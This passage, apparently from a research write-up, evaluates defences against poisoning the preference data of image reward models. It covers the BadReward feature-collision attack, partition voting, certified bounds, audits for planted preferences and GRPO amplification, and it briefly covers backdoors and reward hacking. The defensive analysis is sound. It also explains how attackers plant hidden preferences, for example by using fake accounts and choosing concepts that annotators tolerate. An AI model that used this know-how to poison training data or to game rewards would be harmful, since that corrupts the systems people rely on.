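An ensemble could still help if the attacker doesn't know all its encoders, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose a collided fruit bowl fools one of three encoders. If a single small network receives all their features, it can lower its loss by relying on the fooled encoder's strawberry feature and ignoring the other two encoders. Real strawberries activate that feature too, so in the two-feature example they get the same bonus of 1.83 as without the ensemble.

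Training three separate reward models and averaging their scores reduces the bonus to 0.61, because only one of them has learned the attacker's preference, but GRPO could still amplify that. Taking the median score instead removes the bonus in this example, since two models score the bowl the same with and without strawberries. Real reward models disagree for many other reasons, so the median would probably keep a little of the bias. This defense also requires the developer to keep at least two of the three encoders out of the attacker's reach.

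Adding a robust encoder to an ordinary one may also help against one attack but not another. The LAION dataset project screens pictures for pornography with a small network on frozen CLIP features, the same structure as a simple reward model. This detector recognised 99.6% of unsafe pictures, but only 28.2% after an attack that used only the encoder. Croce and colleagues added a robust encoder, which raised the figure under attack to 91.0%. But the combined detector did worse than the original when the attacker altered safe pictures to look unsafe. It accepted only 9.3% of them, compared with 13.1% for the original and 56.4% for the robust encoder alone.

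### Does it help to train the encoder as well?

Unfreezing the encoder looks promising, but reward models lack an advantage that classifiers have. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the whole classifier, the original feature-collision attack failed with a single poisoned image. That image, a frog, was labeled "frog", while the airplanes it resembled in feature space were labeled "airplane", so the training loss stayed high until the network separated them.

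A preference dataset may have no such conflict. The collided fruit bowl won its comparison, and few clean pairs mark strawberries as the loser. The ranking loss can fall without separating the two, so it puts little pressure on the encoder to correct the error. Training on tens of thousands of other pairs may still shift the features enough to break the collision, but only by accident. Unfreezing the encoder would therefore probably help less than the results on classifiers suggest.

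An attacker can also plan for an encoder that is harder to fool. Jian and Yang's method predicts the effect of a training step from a model's public weights. It could include the image encoder's weights too, though they did not test it on a reward model.

Results are mixed on whether fine-tuning a robust encoder makes it easier to fool. Malik and colleagues found that letting the image encoder change during adversarial training of LLaVA lowered the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a FARE-trained encoder on NIGHTS without any attacked images, and its accuracy under attack rose from 74.3% to 85.6%. They suspect that NIGHTS is easy enough for the encoder to rely on a few robust features. General preference data cover far more than NIGHTS, so freezing a robust encoder seems safer until someone has compared it with fine-tuning on such data.

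Starting from an ordinary encoder and adding adversarial training later may be the worst option. When Malik and colleagues did this with LLaVA and the original CLIP, the caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was still zero.

### Newer reward models

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025), a widely cited example of a reward model built on a vision-language model, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL and adds a small network that outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single score. A wide spread moves the predicted probability towards 50%, which reduces the loss on a pair that the model gets wrong. This is meant for pairs on which annotators disagree. A collided image that clearly beats a poor one is easy to predict, so widening the spread would not reduce the loss.

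Ma and colleagues also collected 9 to 19 votes per pair for most of their data and trained only on pairs with annotator confidence above 95%. This is a strong defence against dishonest voters but, like other filters that select clear winners, it may favour BadReward's pairs.

Adding a language model behind the image encoder does not by itself prevent altered images from fooling the system. Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 attempts to force LLaVA to write a chosen sentence, using pixel changes of at most 2/255. All 150 succeeded with the original CLIP encoder, and none did with the robust encoders. Qwen2-VL is a different network, so it may not respond the same way, but its size is not evidence that it would resist these attacks.

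Papers on image reward models often use "robust" to mean something other than resistance to attack. HPSv3 addresses inconsistent annotators. *AutoRubric-T2I* addresses reward hacking, in which the generator learns to exploit flaws in the score, and shows an image that scored highly on HPSv3 despite violating details of the prompt. Ban and colleagues also guard against reward hacking. They add random noise to their training images, but this is much weaker preparation than adversarial training because random changes mostly cancel out. No published work appears to test any of these three systems on poisoned preferences. The two reward models that Duan and colleagues poisoned used ordinary frozen CLIP and BLIP encoders.

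### Practising on home-made poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to defend image classifiers against poisoning. The method splits each batch of training images into two groups. It treats one group as targets and briefly runs a poisoning attack on the other, altering those images so that training on them would make the current network mislabel the targets. The network then trains on both groups with their correct labels.

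The developer doesn't need data known to be clean, but has to choose in advance how large an alteration to prepare for. Geiping and colleagues tested the method against several attacks, including feature collision. They report that it withstood adaptive attacks and reduced accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training did.

Moving this to preference data raises a problem. A classifier's target has a correct label, so the developer knows what the network should say about it. A picture of strawberries has no correct score. The developer could instead penalise any difference between the scores of an image and its altered copy:

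$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big) + \gamma \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big|\,r(p,x_w+\delta)-r(p,x_w)\,\big|.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the encoder is frozen and easy to fool, the small network on top can satisfy the penalty only by ignoring every feature an attacker can forge. In the two-feature example, it would have to give strawberries a weight of zero, and quality too if the attacker can forge that. The method therefore needs a trainable encoder or one that is already robust. It also has to start from a submitted image, which may already be collided, so the penalty would partly protect the attacker's version of the picture. These two problems make the method a less obvious choice than a robust encoder trained on unrelated photographs.

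### Pictures that need no disguise

Even with a perfect encoder, an attacker can still poison the data by pairing a good picture that clearly shows strawberries with a poor one that doesn't. Annotators in the BadReward study preferred such unaltered images in 70.83% of pairs. A encoder that is harder to fool doesn't prevent this attack, because the images contain no perturbation and the encoder detects strawberries that are actually there.

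How much this would teach the reward model depends on how well the encoder registers the faults in the poor picture. A win rate of 70.83% corresponds to a margin of 0.89 between the two scores. Whatever part of that margin the difference in quality doesn't explain goes to strawberries. Suppose the concept feature is 1 when strawberries are visible:

| What the features show about the poor picture | Margin explained by quality | Weight on strawberries |
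|---|---|---|
| None of its faults | 0 | 0.89 |
| A typical difference in quality | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Its faults as clearly as people see them | 2.40 | −1.51 |

The last row uses the collided images' win rate, 91.67%, to measure how much better a good picture looks without visible strawberries. An encoder that detected the faults this clearly would show that people count the unrequested feature against a picture, and training would steer the reward away from it. In the other two cases the attack works, but the feature's weight is far below the 2.29 that collided images produced in the same example.

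Attackers would therefore look for faults that people notice and encoders miss, such as a sixth finger or a garbled pattern. Robust encoders could make this easier if adversarial training made them less accurate on such details. Attackers can also choose a concept that people are unlikely to object to. The 70.83% is an average over six concepts, and annotators probably object less to strawberries in a fruit bowl than to blood.

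The size of this remaining threat is unknown, because Duan and colleagues' main experiments don't include a reward model trained on honest votes for unaltered images.

A reward for leaving out unrequested things could offset some of the planted preference. Ban and colleagues use one alongside their preference reward. A vision-language model answers a checklist about each generated picture, including questions about extra objects, and the reward is the share of answers that meet the requirements. But this reward applies only to prompts that another model has classified as strict. For an open prompt, such as a country road in an Impressionist style, Ban and colleagues treat added flowers or a passer-by as a legitimate creative choice. "A bowl of fruit" would probably count as open too, and the checklist would then do nothing to discourage the strawberries.

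## Can any training method guarantee a limit on the damage?

How well the defences so far work depends on what the attacker does, such as how large the alterations are or which encoder they target. Some training methods instead guarantee mathematically that if the attacker controls no more than a stated amount of the data, the result can't change by more than a stated amount, whatever the poisoned examples contain. The most useful of these guarantees comes from work on image classifiers, and nobody seems to have tested it on a reward model for images.

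### A vote among models with separate data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training images into $k$ non-overlapping parts and train a separate classifier on each. The $k$ classifiers then vote on each new image. A poisoned training image is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote.

Suppose that without poison class A would get $n_A$ votes and the runner-up, class B, would get $n_B$. An attacker who corrupts $h$ parts can at worst move $h$ votes from A to B. A loses $h$ votes and B gains $h$, so the lead shrinks by $2h$, and A still wins if

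$$n_A - n_B > 2h.$$

With 100 parts and a vote of 80 to 20, the lead is 60, and the result holds against up to 29 corrupted parts. Corrupting more than half the parts can overturn even a unanimous vote.

The proof requires that adding an image affects only the part it is assigned to. If the developer filled the parts by position in a list, one extra image could push all the later ones into different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part using only the sum of its pixel values. They also sort each part and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same classifier. Altering an image already in the dataset counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in another part. Each new pair that BadReward adds counts as one change.

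The proof doesn't depend on whether a label is correct or what the pixels look like, so it covers collided images as fully as flipped labels. The disadvantage is that each classifier learns from very little data. The table shows the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of training-set changes that at least half the test pictures were provably safe against.

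| Dataset and method | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Photographs, shared features | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 label flips |
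| Photographs, shared features | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 label flips |
| Photographs, shared features | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 label flips |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 poor classifiers work well when combined. On photographs, classifiers trained from scratch on small parts of the data were too weak, and using more parts made the guarantee worse. The last three rows are much better because all the classifiers shared one encoder and only the final layer was trained separately. But the encoder learned from all the training images, without their labels, so an altered image could affect every classifier. The guarantee in those rows therefore covers only flipped labels.

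A reward model on a frozen public encoder avoids this restriction. CLIP's developers trained it before the preference dataset existed, so a poisoned pair can't change it. If a developer trains 100 small networks on top of the same frozen CLIP, the encoder will still give a collided image misleading features, but only the one network that trains on the poisoned pair will learn from it. Freezing the encoder makes BadReward possible, but it also keeps the compute for this defence low. The developer computes each image's features once, and training 100 small networks on a hundredth of the data each takes about as much compute as training one on all of it. A developer who retrained the encoder on the preference data would need 100 separate copies of it.

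### From votes to rewards

The simplest way to apply this to preferences is to have the 100 reward models vote on which of two images is better. The same proof applies, with the two images in place of the classes. If the better fruit bowl won by 65 votes to 35, the lead would be 30 and the result would hold with up to 14 corrupted parts.

GRPO needs scores as well as winners, so a developer could take the median of the models' scores. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its ranking loss, so the developer would first subtract each model's average over the group of images. If an attacker corrupts $h$ models, the median moves by at most $h$ places in the ordered list of clean scores. With 101 models whose scores for an image form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, five corrupted models can move the median by about 0.06. By comparison, a single poisoned reward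 model in the two-feature example gave a bowl with strawberries a bonus of 1.83.

However, GRPO could amplify even a gap of 0.06 between equally good fruit bowls. To prevent this, the developer could count a preference only when it wins the vote by more than $2h$, and treat everything else as a tie. An attacker who controls $h$ parts could then neither reverse a preference nor create one where the clean models were evenly split, though they could still push a slight existing preference past the threshold. With $h = 5$, the developer would ignore any result closer than 56 to 44, including many genuine preferences.

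DPO has no reward model to copy, and there is no obvious way to take a vote among 100 generators. A developer could instead have the committee of reward models choose the winners among images from its own generator, as the NextStep-1 team did with a single reward model, and run DPO on those pairs. The generator would then never train on the submitted images.

### Splitting by contributor

The vote guarantees nothing if the poison reaches every part. With 900 poisoned pairs spread at random over 100 parts, each part gets nine on average. The chance that a given part gets none is $0.99^{900}$, or about 0.01%, so all 100 models have probably trained on some poison. The attack might weaken in practice, because nine pairs may be too few for a small network to learn from, but the poison ratio in each part is still about 2%.

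Using more parts doesn't solve this for a dataset of 44,900 pairs. Outvoting 900 corrupted parts takes more than 1,800 parts, which leaves about 25 pairs in each. A developer with 5 million pairs could make 11,000 parts of about 450 pairs each. If 900 of those parts were corrupted, any preference with a lead of more than 1,800 votes, roughly 58% to 42%, would be safe. That protects against a fixed number of poisoned pairs, but a poison ratio of 2% would mean 100,000 of them, again enough to reach every part.

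A developer can get a useful guarantee from a smaller dataset by splitting it by contributor instead of by individual pair, so that all pairs from one account go to the same part. If an attacker submits 900 pairs from five accounts, at most five parts are corrupt. The models for those parts may be badly poisoned, each with about 180 collided images among 440 clean pairs, but the other 95 models can outvote them whenever the winning choice would lead by more than 10 votes without the poison. The guarantee depends on how many accounts the attacker has, regardless of how many pairs each one submits.

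This leaves about 440 clean pairs for each model. If 1% of prompts mention fruit, only four or five of those pairs are about fruit, so each model would learn little about what makes a good fruit bowl. The results with shared features suggest that a committee can make up for weak members, but those results used class labels, which are much more reliable than preferences. The parts would also differ in size if a few contributors supplied most of the data.

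The accounts also have to belong to different people. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) warns that attackers may create fake accounts or take over those of legitimate users. With 100 parts, the guarantee fails completely once the attacker has accounts in 50 of them. The cap of 50 pairs per account forces the attacker to open 18 accounts, but those can corrupt 18 parts instead of five. A preference would then need a vote of at least 69 to 31 to be safe.

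Developers who merge public datasets can treat each dataset as one part, which protects against a single poisoned dataset without needing to know anyone's identity. This works less well against a company whose image generator supplies poisoned candidates, because its images are paired with those from other generators throughout the data. The developer would have to divide the generators into groups and discard every pair whose images come from different groups.

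### Consensus without separate data

Other methods also rely on agreement between reward models but let them learn from the same data. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two text reward models check each other's selected training pairs and filter out those that look noisy. With 40% noise in the preferences, this raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points.

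This would probably not stop BadReward. Both models train on data from the same poisoned pool, so they can learn the same preference for strawberries. Each would then easily predict the other's collided pairs and approve them. The partition vote works because most of its members are trained on no poisoned data.

Relying on agreement among annotators has the same weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. Like the filters that keep only clear winners, it would probably favour BadReward's pairs.

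*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that adding near-duplicates of an answer can significantly change the reward that standard training learns, and prevents this by weighting answers according to their similarity to others. Its guarantee probably doesn't apply to 900 collided images that all have strawberry-like features. The idea comes from social choice theory, where clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. A collided fruit bowl is a near-copy of a strawberry picture only in the encoder's features, and annotators still judge it as a good picture of plain fruit. The weighting might reduce the poison's influence anyway, but it would also reduce the influence of unpoisoned pictures of strawberries.

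### Theorems about corrupted preferences

Several teams have proved that particular RLHF methods still work when some preferences are corrupt. Most of these results concern flipped labels. Bukharin and colleagues' method, R3M, provably recovers the true reward only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so the guarantee doesn't cover a constant share of wrong labels, such as 2%.

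*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* has a broader threat model. The attacker may inspect the dataset and change a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs in any way, including their features, so collided pairs formally fit the threat model. The method trims unlikely labels. It also filters out unusual feature differences before it fits the reward model. The main theorem limits how much true reward the tuned policy can lose, on average, compared with the best possible policy.

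The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in $d$ known features and that the clean data have uniform coverage. Uniform coverage means that, in every direction of the feature space, the average squared difference between the images in a pair is at least $\xi$. The theorem also requires $\xi \ge 5\varepsilon$.

These conditions are very demanding for image features. If every list of features has a length of at most 1, two images are at most 2 apart, and their squared differences over all $d$ directions add up to at most 4. The direction with the least coverage therefore gets at most $4/d$, so

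$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\xi}{5} \le \frac{0.8}{d}.$$

With CLIP's 768 features, the theorem can apply only if the poison ratio is below about 0.1%, or 47 pairs in a dataset of 44,900. BadReward used about 19 times as many. The theorem's guarantee is weakest for the concepts that are easiest to plant. In the two-feature example, the clean pairs never differ in strawberries, so $\xi$ is zero and there is no guarantee at any poison ratio.

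The same work also has bounds under weaker assumptions, which require coverage only where the desired policy needs it, but they are too loose to be useful here. For 768 features and 2% poison, the first bound limits the loss to about 160, even with all its other constants set to 1, while the largest possible loss in the model is about 55. A bound on the average loss would also do little to limit the damage from a single trigger. If 1% of prompts mention fruit, a generator can fail on all of them and lose very little reward on average.

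Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study a learner that asks for new preferences as it goes. Their algorithm, R-P2R, compares each new item with a fixed reference $n$ times and estimates its reward from the share of wins. The attacker may flip up to $C$ of the $n$ answers for each item, and the developer has to know $C$. R-P2R compensates by raising the share of wins, $a$, to

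$$a + \frac{C}{C+n}(1-a).$$

With 100 answers, five possible flips and 60 wins, the share of wins rises from 0.60 to about 0.62. The theorem guarantees that, with enough comparisons per item, the learner still finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. For large $C$, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to $C$. If the attacker can flip any number of answers, no algorithm can help.

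R-P2R's guarantee doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters images but flips no answers. Since $C = 0$ in this case, R-P2R becomes identical to the ordinary undefended algorithm. Duan and colleagues still cite R-P2R among the methods that might reduce sensitivity to their clean-label attack.

The experiment is also weak evidence that R-P2R protects against flipped answers. A simulated agent on an 11-by-11 grid chose the best move 97.72% of the time both with R-P2R under attack and with the ordinary algorithm under no attack. But the formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion simulated answers per item, of which the attacker flipped fewer than one in a million. When the team tested the ordinary algorithm under attack, it used only a much stronger attacker, so the experiment doesn't show that R-P2R made any difference.

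Yang and colleagues proved a bound for Trim-K, which removes the $K$ pairs with the largest feature differences. The bound limits how far any set of up to $K$ flipped labels can push the model from the one ordinary DPO would learn on clean data. The proof relies on the fact that flipping a label doesn't change the size of those differences. Altering an image does, so the theorem doesn't cover collided pairs either. The bound is also looser when the pairs vary little in some direction, the same weakness as before.

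### Limiting the influence of each pair

A developer can also limit how much any single preference pair affects training. Gradient clipping does this by shrinking any pair's gradient longer than $c$ to length $c$. Combined with the usual penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, clipping guarantees a limit on the damage from poisoned pairs when the reward model is linear.

Before poisoning, the push from the clean pairs exactly balances the pull of the penalty, which is $\mu w_{\text{clean}}$. If the attacker's pairs replace a share $\rho$ of the data, they upset this balance by at most $\rho\,(c + \mu\lVert w_{\text{clean}}\rVert)$. The penalty resists movement in every direction with a strength of at least $\mu$, so the weights can shift by at most

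$$\rho\left(\frac{c}{\mu} + \lVert w_{\text{clean}}\rVert\right).$$

In the two-feature example, suppose $c = 1$, the poison ratio is 2% and the penalty is strong, at $\mu = 0.1$. The clean quality weight is then 0.475, and the poison can shift the weights by at most 0.21. Before the attack, a good bowl without strawberries scores 0.285 higher than a poor bowl with them. The two bowls' features are exactly 1 apart, so the attack can reduce this lead by at most 0.21, and the good bowl is certain to keep the higher score. With a weaker penalty of $\mu = 0.01$, the possible shift grows to about 2 and the guarantee is useless, even though the actual attack does much less damage.

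Unlike the coverage theorems, this bound doesn't require the clean data to cover strawberries. But it limits the influence of equally rare honest preferences just as tightly, and the penalty alone has the same drawback. The bound also grows with the poison ratio, and GRPO might still amplify a small remaining bias.

Differential privacy adds random noise to training so that the result reveals almost nothing about any single record. This also limits poisoning, because if two datasets differ in one pair, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most a factor of $e^{\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means stronger protection. If they differ in 900 pairs, the factor is $e^{900\tau}$. A developer who wants 900 poisoned pairs to at most double the chance of a strong preference for strawberries needs $\tau = \ln 2/900$, or about 0.0008. At $\tau = 1$, which is ample to protect a single pair,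 the factor for 900 pairs has 391 digits, which is too large to be a useful limit.

A standard method for linear models is to train with the penalty and then add noise to the finished weights. With 768 features, 44,900 pairs and $\mu = 0.1$, protecting against 900 poisoned pairs takes so much noise that it typically changes the score difference between two images by about 16 when their features are 1 apart. The honest difference in the example was 0.285, so the noise would make the reward model useless.

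But the noise shrinks in proportion as the dataset grows. With 5 million pairs, it would change the difference by about 0.14, which a developer might accept. Like the partition vote, differential privacy is much more practical against a fixed number of poisoned pairs in a very large dataset than against a fixed share of the data. These figures are calculations for a simple linear model, and only an experiment could show how the noise would affect a real image reward model.

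### What no method can guarantee

A partition vote may be close to the best possible defense. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to make accurate predictions, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned ones proportional to $N/n$. Partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit if it uses the learner that needs the least data. For a reward model that needs 440 pairs, a dataset of 44,900 gives a ratio of about 100. If the conjecture is right, tolerating more poison requires more data or a model that learns from fewer pairs. The conjecture concerns poison that can be anywhere in the dataset, so it doesn't rule out the stronger guarantee a developer gets from knowing who contributed what.

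The frozen encoder imposes another limit. If a feature collision is exact, a poisoned pair has the same features as an honest pair in which people preferred the picture with strawberries. A training method that uses only features and labels gets the same input in both cases, so it learns the same reward. It can't remove the planted preference without also removing an honest one with equal support. To tell them apart, it would need other information, such as the contributor's identity, the pixels or the features from a second encoder.

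A well-known result about backdoors is less discouraging for this problem than it sounds. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that nobody else can feasibly detect. The classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a hidden digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can run the classifier but not inspect it would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it misbehaves. They also showed that, for one simple type of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

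The attacker in this proof trains the model, whereas in BadReward an honest developer does the training and the attacker only contributes data. The proof therefore doesn't rule out guarantees like the partition vote. BadReward also has no secret key. Its triggers are words that ordinary users type, and the attack succeeds only if strawberries visibly appear in the pictures. The proof matters more to a developer who downloads a reward model from a stranger, because no feasible test can certify that such a model is free of backdoors. The proof leaves open whether an attacker could plant an equally well-hidden backdoor through preference data alone.

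## Can later checks catch a reward model that is already poisoned?

If poisoned pairs get past screening and robust training, the reward model will score fruit bowls higher when they contain strawberries. Under GRPO, the generator still has to learn that preference from the reward model, so the developer can test the reward model before using it, watch the generator during tuning, or filter the finished pictures. Duan and colleagues tested only the filters. The argument for the other two checks is based on calculation and on research into ordinary reward errors.

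### Why a small bias is enough under GRPO

Suppose a poisoned reward model slightly prefers images with strawberries. GRPO samples four fruit bowls. Three have no strawberries and score 0.50, and one has strawberries and scores 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.0087, so the strawberry image gets an advantage of 0.015/0.0087, or about 1.7. If a defence shrinks the bias tenfold, to 0.002, the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold and the advantage is still 1.7. More generally, if one image scores higher than $G-1$ others that tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, however small the gap. This is 4.8 for a group of 24, the size used in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments.

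Real scores also vary with quality. If differences in quality typically move scores by 0.1, a bias of 0.02 adds about 0.2 to the advantage, and a bias of 0.002 adds about 0.02. A defence therefore helps only if it shrinks the bias relative to the differences in quality.

The same arithmetic causes problems even without an attacker. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, point out that scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 produce the same advantages as scores ten times further apart, although the small gaps may be noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, show that the size of each update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation. They add that capping the advantages only slows the drift towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

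An obvious fix is to subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GARDO* while tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. The average score from HPSv3, which was not used in training, was 9.70 before tuning, 8.11 after ordinary GRPO and 8.32 after GRPO without the division. Under this rule, a planted bias would have less effect per step but would still push the model in the same direction at every step.

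Sun and colleagues also raise the difference from the mean, $\Delta r$, to a power above one:

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a gap one tenth the size counts one hundredth as much. This should suppress a faint bias, but it could make a strong one worse. In the two-feature example, strawberries are worth 1.83 points and the honest difference in quality is worth 0.62, so squaring the gaps increases the advantage for strawberries from about threefold to almost ninefold.

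Wang and colleagues replace scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This makes the reward less sensitive to noise in the scores, but a planted preference is consistent, so win rates don't remove it. If the bowl with strawberries wins all three of its comparisons and the other bowls split the remaining wins evenly, its advantage is again 1.7.

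### What the loop depends on

DPO has no such loop because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. It doesn't score the generator's new pictures and reinforce the same preference again, and each pair affects training less as the generator learns it.

Some variants of DPO restore the feedback loop between the generator and the reward model. The *Flow-GRPO* experiments included an online version that generated new images with a recent copy of the generator and paired the highest-scoring image in each group with the lowest-scoring one. It did better than ordinary DPO, so developers have a reason to use it. With a poisoned reward model, however, bowls with strawberries would keep being chosen as the better image. A method called GDRO instead trains on images generated in advance. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid amplifying reward errors. A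 poisoned reward model could still favour strawberries in those images, but the changes it caused in the generator couldn't affect later training images.

GRPO's loop needs something to reinforce. If the generator adds the concept to a share $p$ of its images, a group of $G$ contains at least one example with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

At 6.25%, the clean rate for strawberries, the chance that at least one image in a group shows the concept is 79% for a group of 24, compared with 23% for the groups of four in the BadReward experiments. At a clean rate of 0.1%, the chance for a group of 24 is only 2.4%, and for the failed attack with anime-style cats it was close to zero. Larger groups therefore make rare concepts easier to plant.

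### Testing for a known preference

If the developer already suspects that the reward model favors strawberries, a simple test is to generate one picture from "a bowl of fruit" and another from "a bowl of fruit with strawberries", then score both against the first prompt. The developer repeats this with many fruit prompts. The reward control rate is the share of pairs in which the picture with strawberries scores higher.

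Duan and colleagues measured their attack with this kind of comparison, and their results suggest it would make a good audit. Across six concepts and two reward models, the clean models scored the target concept higher in 8% to 56% of comparisons, and the poisoned models did so in 88% to 100%. A threshold of 75% would have separated all twelve poisoned models from the clean ones. The test prompts came from two language models that had not written the poisoned prompts, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the attacker's wording.

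The pictures in this audit contain real strawberries, so the disguise that hid the poisoned pairs no longer matters. But annotators don't strongly like any of the six concepts, and the same threshold would also flag a clean reward model that preferred, say, smiling faces in 90% of portraits. Testing unrelated prompts can help distinguish planted preferences from genuine ones. A general preference for bright red objects should appear in many kinds of pictures, whereas a planted preference for strawberries should be strongest in pictures of fruit, though some genuine preferences are just as specific.

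### Searching for an unknown preference

The developer usually knows neither the trigger nor the concept. Testing 10,000 common phrases against 1,000 concepts means ten million combinations, or 400 million images at 20 pairs per combination. At an assumed one second per image, this would take about 111,000 hours on one graphics card. Even a reward model with no preferences would, by chance, favour the concept in at least 18 of 20 pairs for about 2,000 combinations. Retesting those would take little compute, but sorting through the preferences the model learned from honest data would take a lot of work.

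Grouping similar phrases shortens the test. Synonyms of a trigger also tend to set off the planted behaviour, so testing one phrase can cover several. If 10,000 phrases fall into 500 groups, 500,000 combinations remain, and testing them takes about 5,600 hours.

The developer could also test the concepts that the generator already draws. Generating 256 images for each of the 10,000 phrases takes about 710 hours. A vision-language model can then list the contents of each image, and the developer can compare the reward model's average scores for images with and without each item. At the clean rate of 6.25%, strawberries would appear in about 16 of the 256 fruit images. A concept with a rate of 1% would appear in only two or three, which is too few for a reliable comparison, although GRPO could still find and reinforce it.

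Researchers who look for backdoors in other models avoid trying every combination. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, takes each possible answer and uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer for almost any picture. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor. Similar searches in text models use gradients to suggest likely trigger words.

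These methods usually look for an artificial trigger, whereas BadReward's triggers are ordinary words. Working backwards could still work on a small reward model that uses CLIP features. For each phrase, the developer finds the change in image features that would raise the score most, then checks which of the 1,000 concepts that change resembles. Subtracting the average result across all phrases removes general preferences. This takes 10,000 searches instead of ten million tests. In the two-feature example, it would find strawberries immediately, because the concept weight is more than twice the quality weight. The result would be less clear with a nonlinear reward model, and each search would take much more computation with a large vision-language model. Duan and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

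### The penalty for drifting

GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original generator works well against ordinary reward errors. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, tuning for object counts and positions without the penalty lowered an automatic image-quality score from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the score was 4.01 and task accuracy was the same (95%), though training took longer. Tuning on PickScore without the penalty also made different random seeds produce almost identical pictures.

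A planted preference is harder to restrain. He and colleagues give the formula for the generator that best balances reward against the penalty:

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A bonus of $b$ for strawberries therefore multiplies their odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. To keep a clean rate of 6.25% from rising above 10%, $b/\beta$ must stay below 0.51. With the bonus of 1.83 from the two-feature example, $\beta$ must be at least 3.6.

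The *Flow-GRPO* experiments used $\beta$ values of 0.01 to 0.04, which are only roughly comparable because GRPO rescales the rewards. But a penalty strong enough to stop the strawberries would also prevent nearly every other change from tuning. At $\beta = 3.6$, the real difference in quality multiplies the ratio of good bowls to poor ones by only 1.2.

The drift penalty is more useful if training has weakened the bias. The regularized reward model in the earlier example gives strawberries a bonus of only 0.29 and the better picture a bonus of 0.57. A $\beta$ of about 0.56 then keeps strawberries below 10% and still multiplies the odds of the good bowl over the poor one by 2.7. Regularization and the drift penalty may therefore work better together than either does alone.

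For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Duan and colleagues followed the original Flow-GRPO implementation, which supports this penalty, and strawberries still appeared in 90% of fruit pictures. Their main experiments don't compare penalty strengths, so it is unclear how much a stronger one would have helped.

### A reward model held back as a check

Developers can also hold back one or more reward models from the generator's training and use them only to check the training reward. GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, treats an image as suspicious if the training reward ranks it much higher than the held-back models do. For example, if an image of a bowl with strawberries beats 90% of its batch under the training reward but only 50% under the held-back models, the difference is 0.4. GARDO applies the drift penalty only to the images with the largest differences, about 10% of the total.

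This worked well on ordinary reward errors. When He and colleagues tuned for text, GARDO reached 92% accuracy after 600 steps, about the same as GRPO without a penalty. Its HPSv3 quality score was 9.75, versus 8.11 for GRPO. A mild penalty on every image, without the division by the standard deviation, protected quality equally well but reached only 86% accuracy.

GARDO would probably flag many of the strawberries, since images from fruit prompts could easily fit within that 10%. But flagging them only adds the drift penalty, which may be too weak. GARDO also replaces its reference with the current generator from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. If strawberries have become somewhat more common by then, the penalty will apply only to increases beyond that new level. A developer worried about poisoning should keep the original reference or leave the flagged images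 out of the update.

The held-back model must be trained on different preference data from the poisoned one, but it can use the same encoder. It checks pictures from the developer's own generator, and any strawberries in those pictures are really there. This check is therefore easier to set up than comparing two encoders on submitted images.

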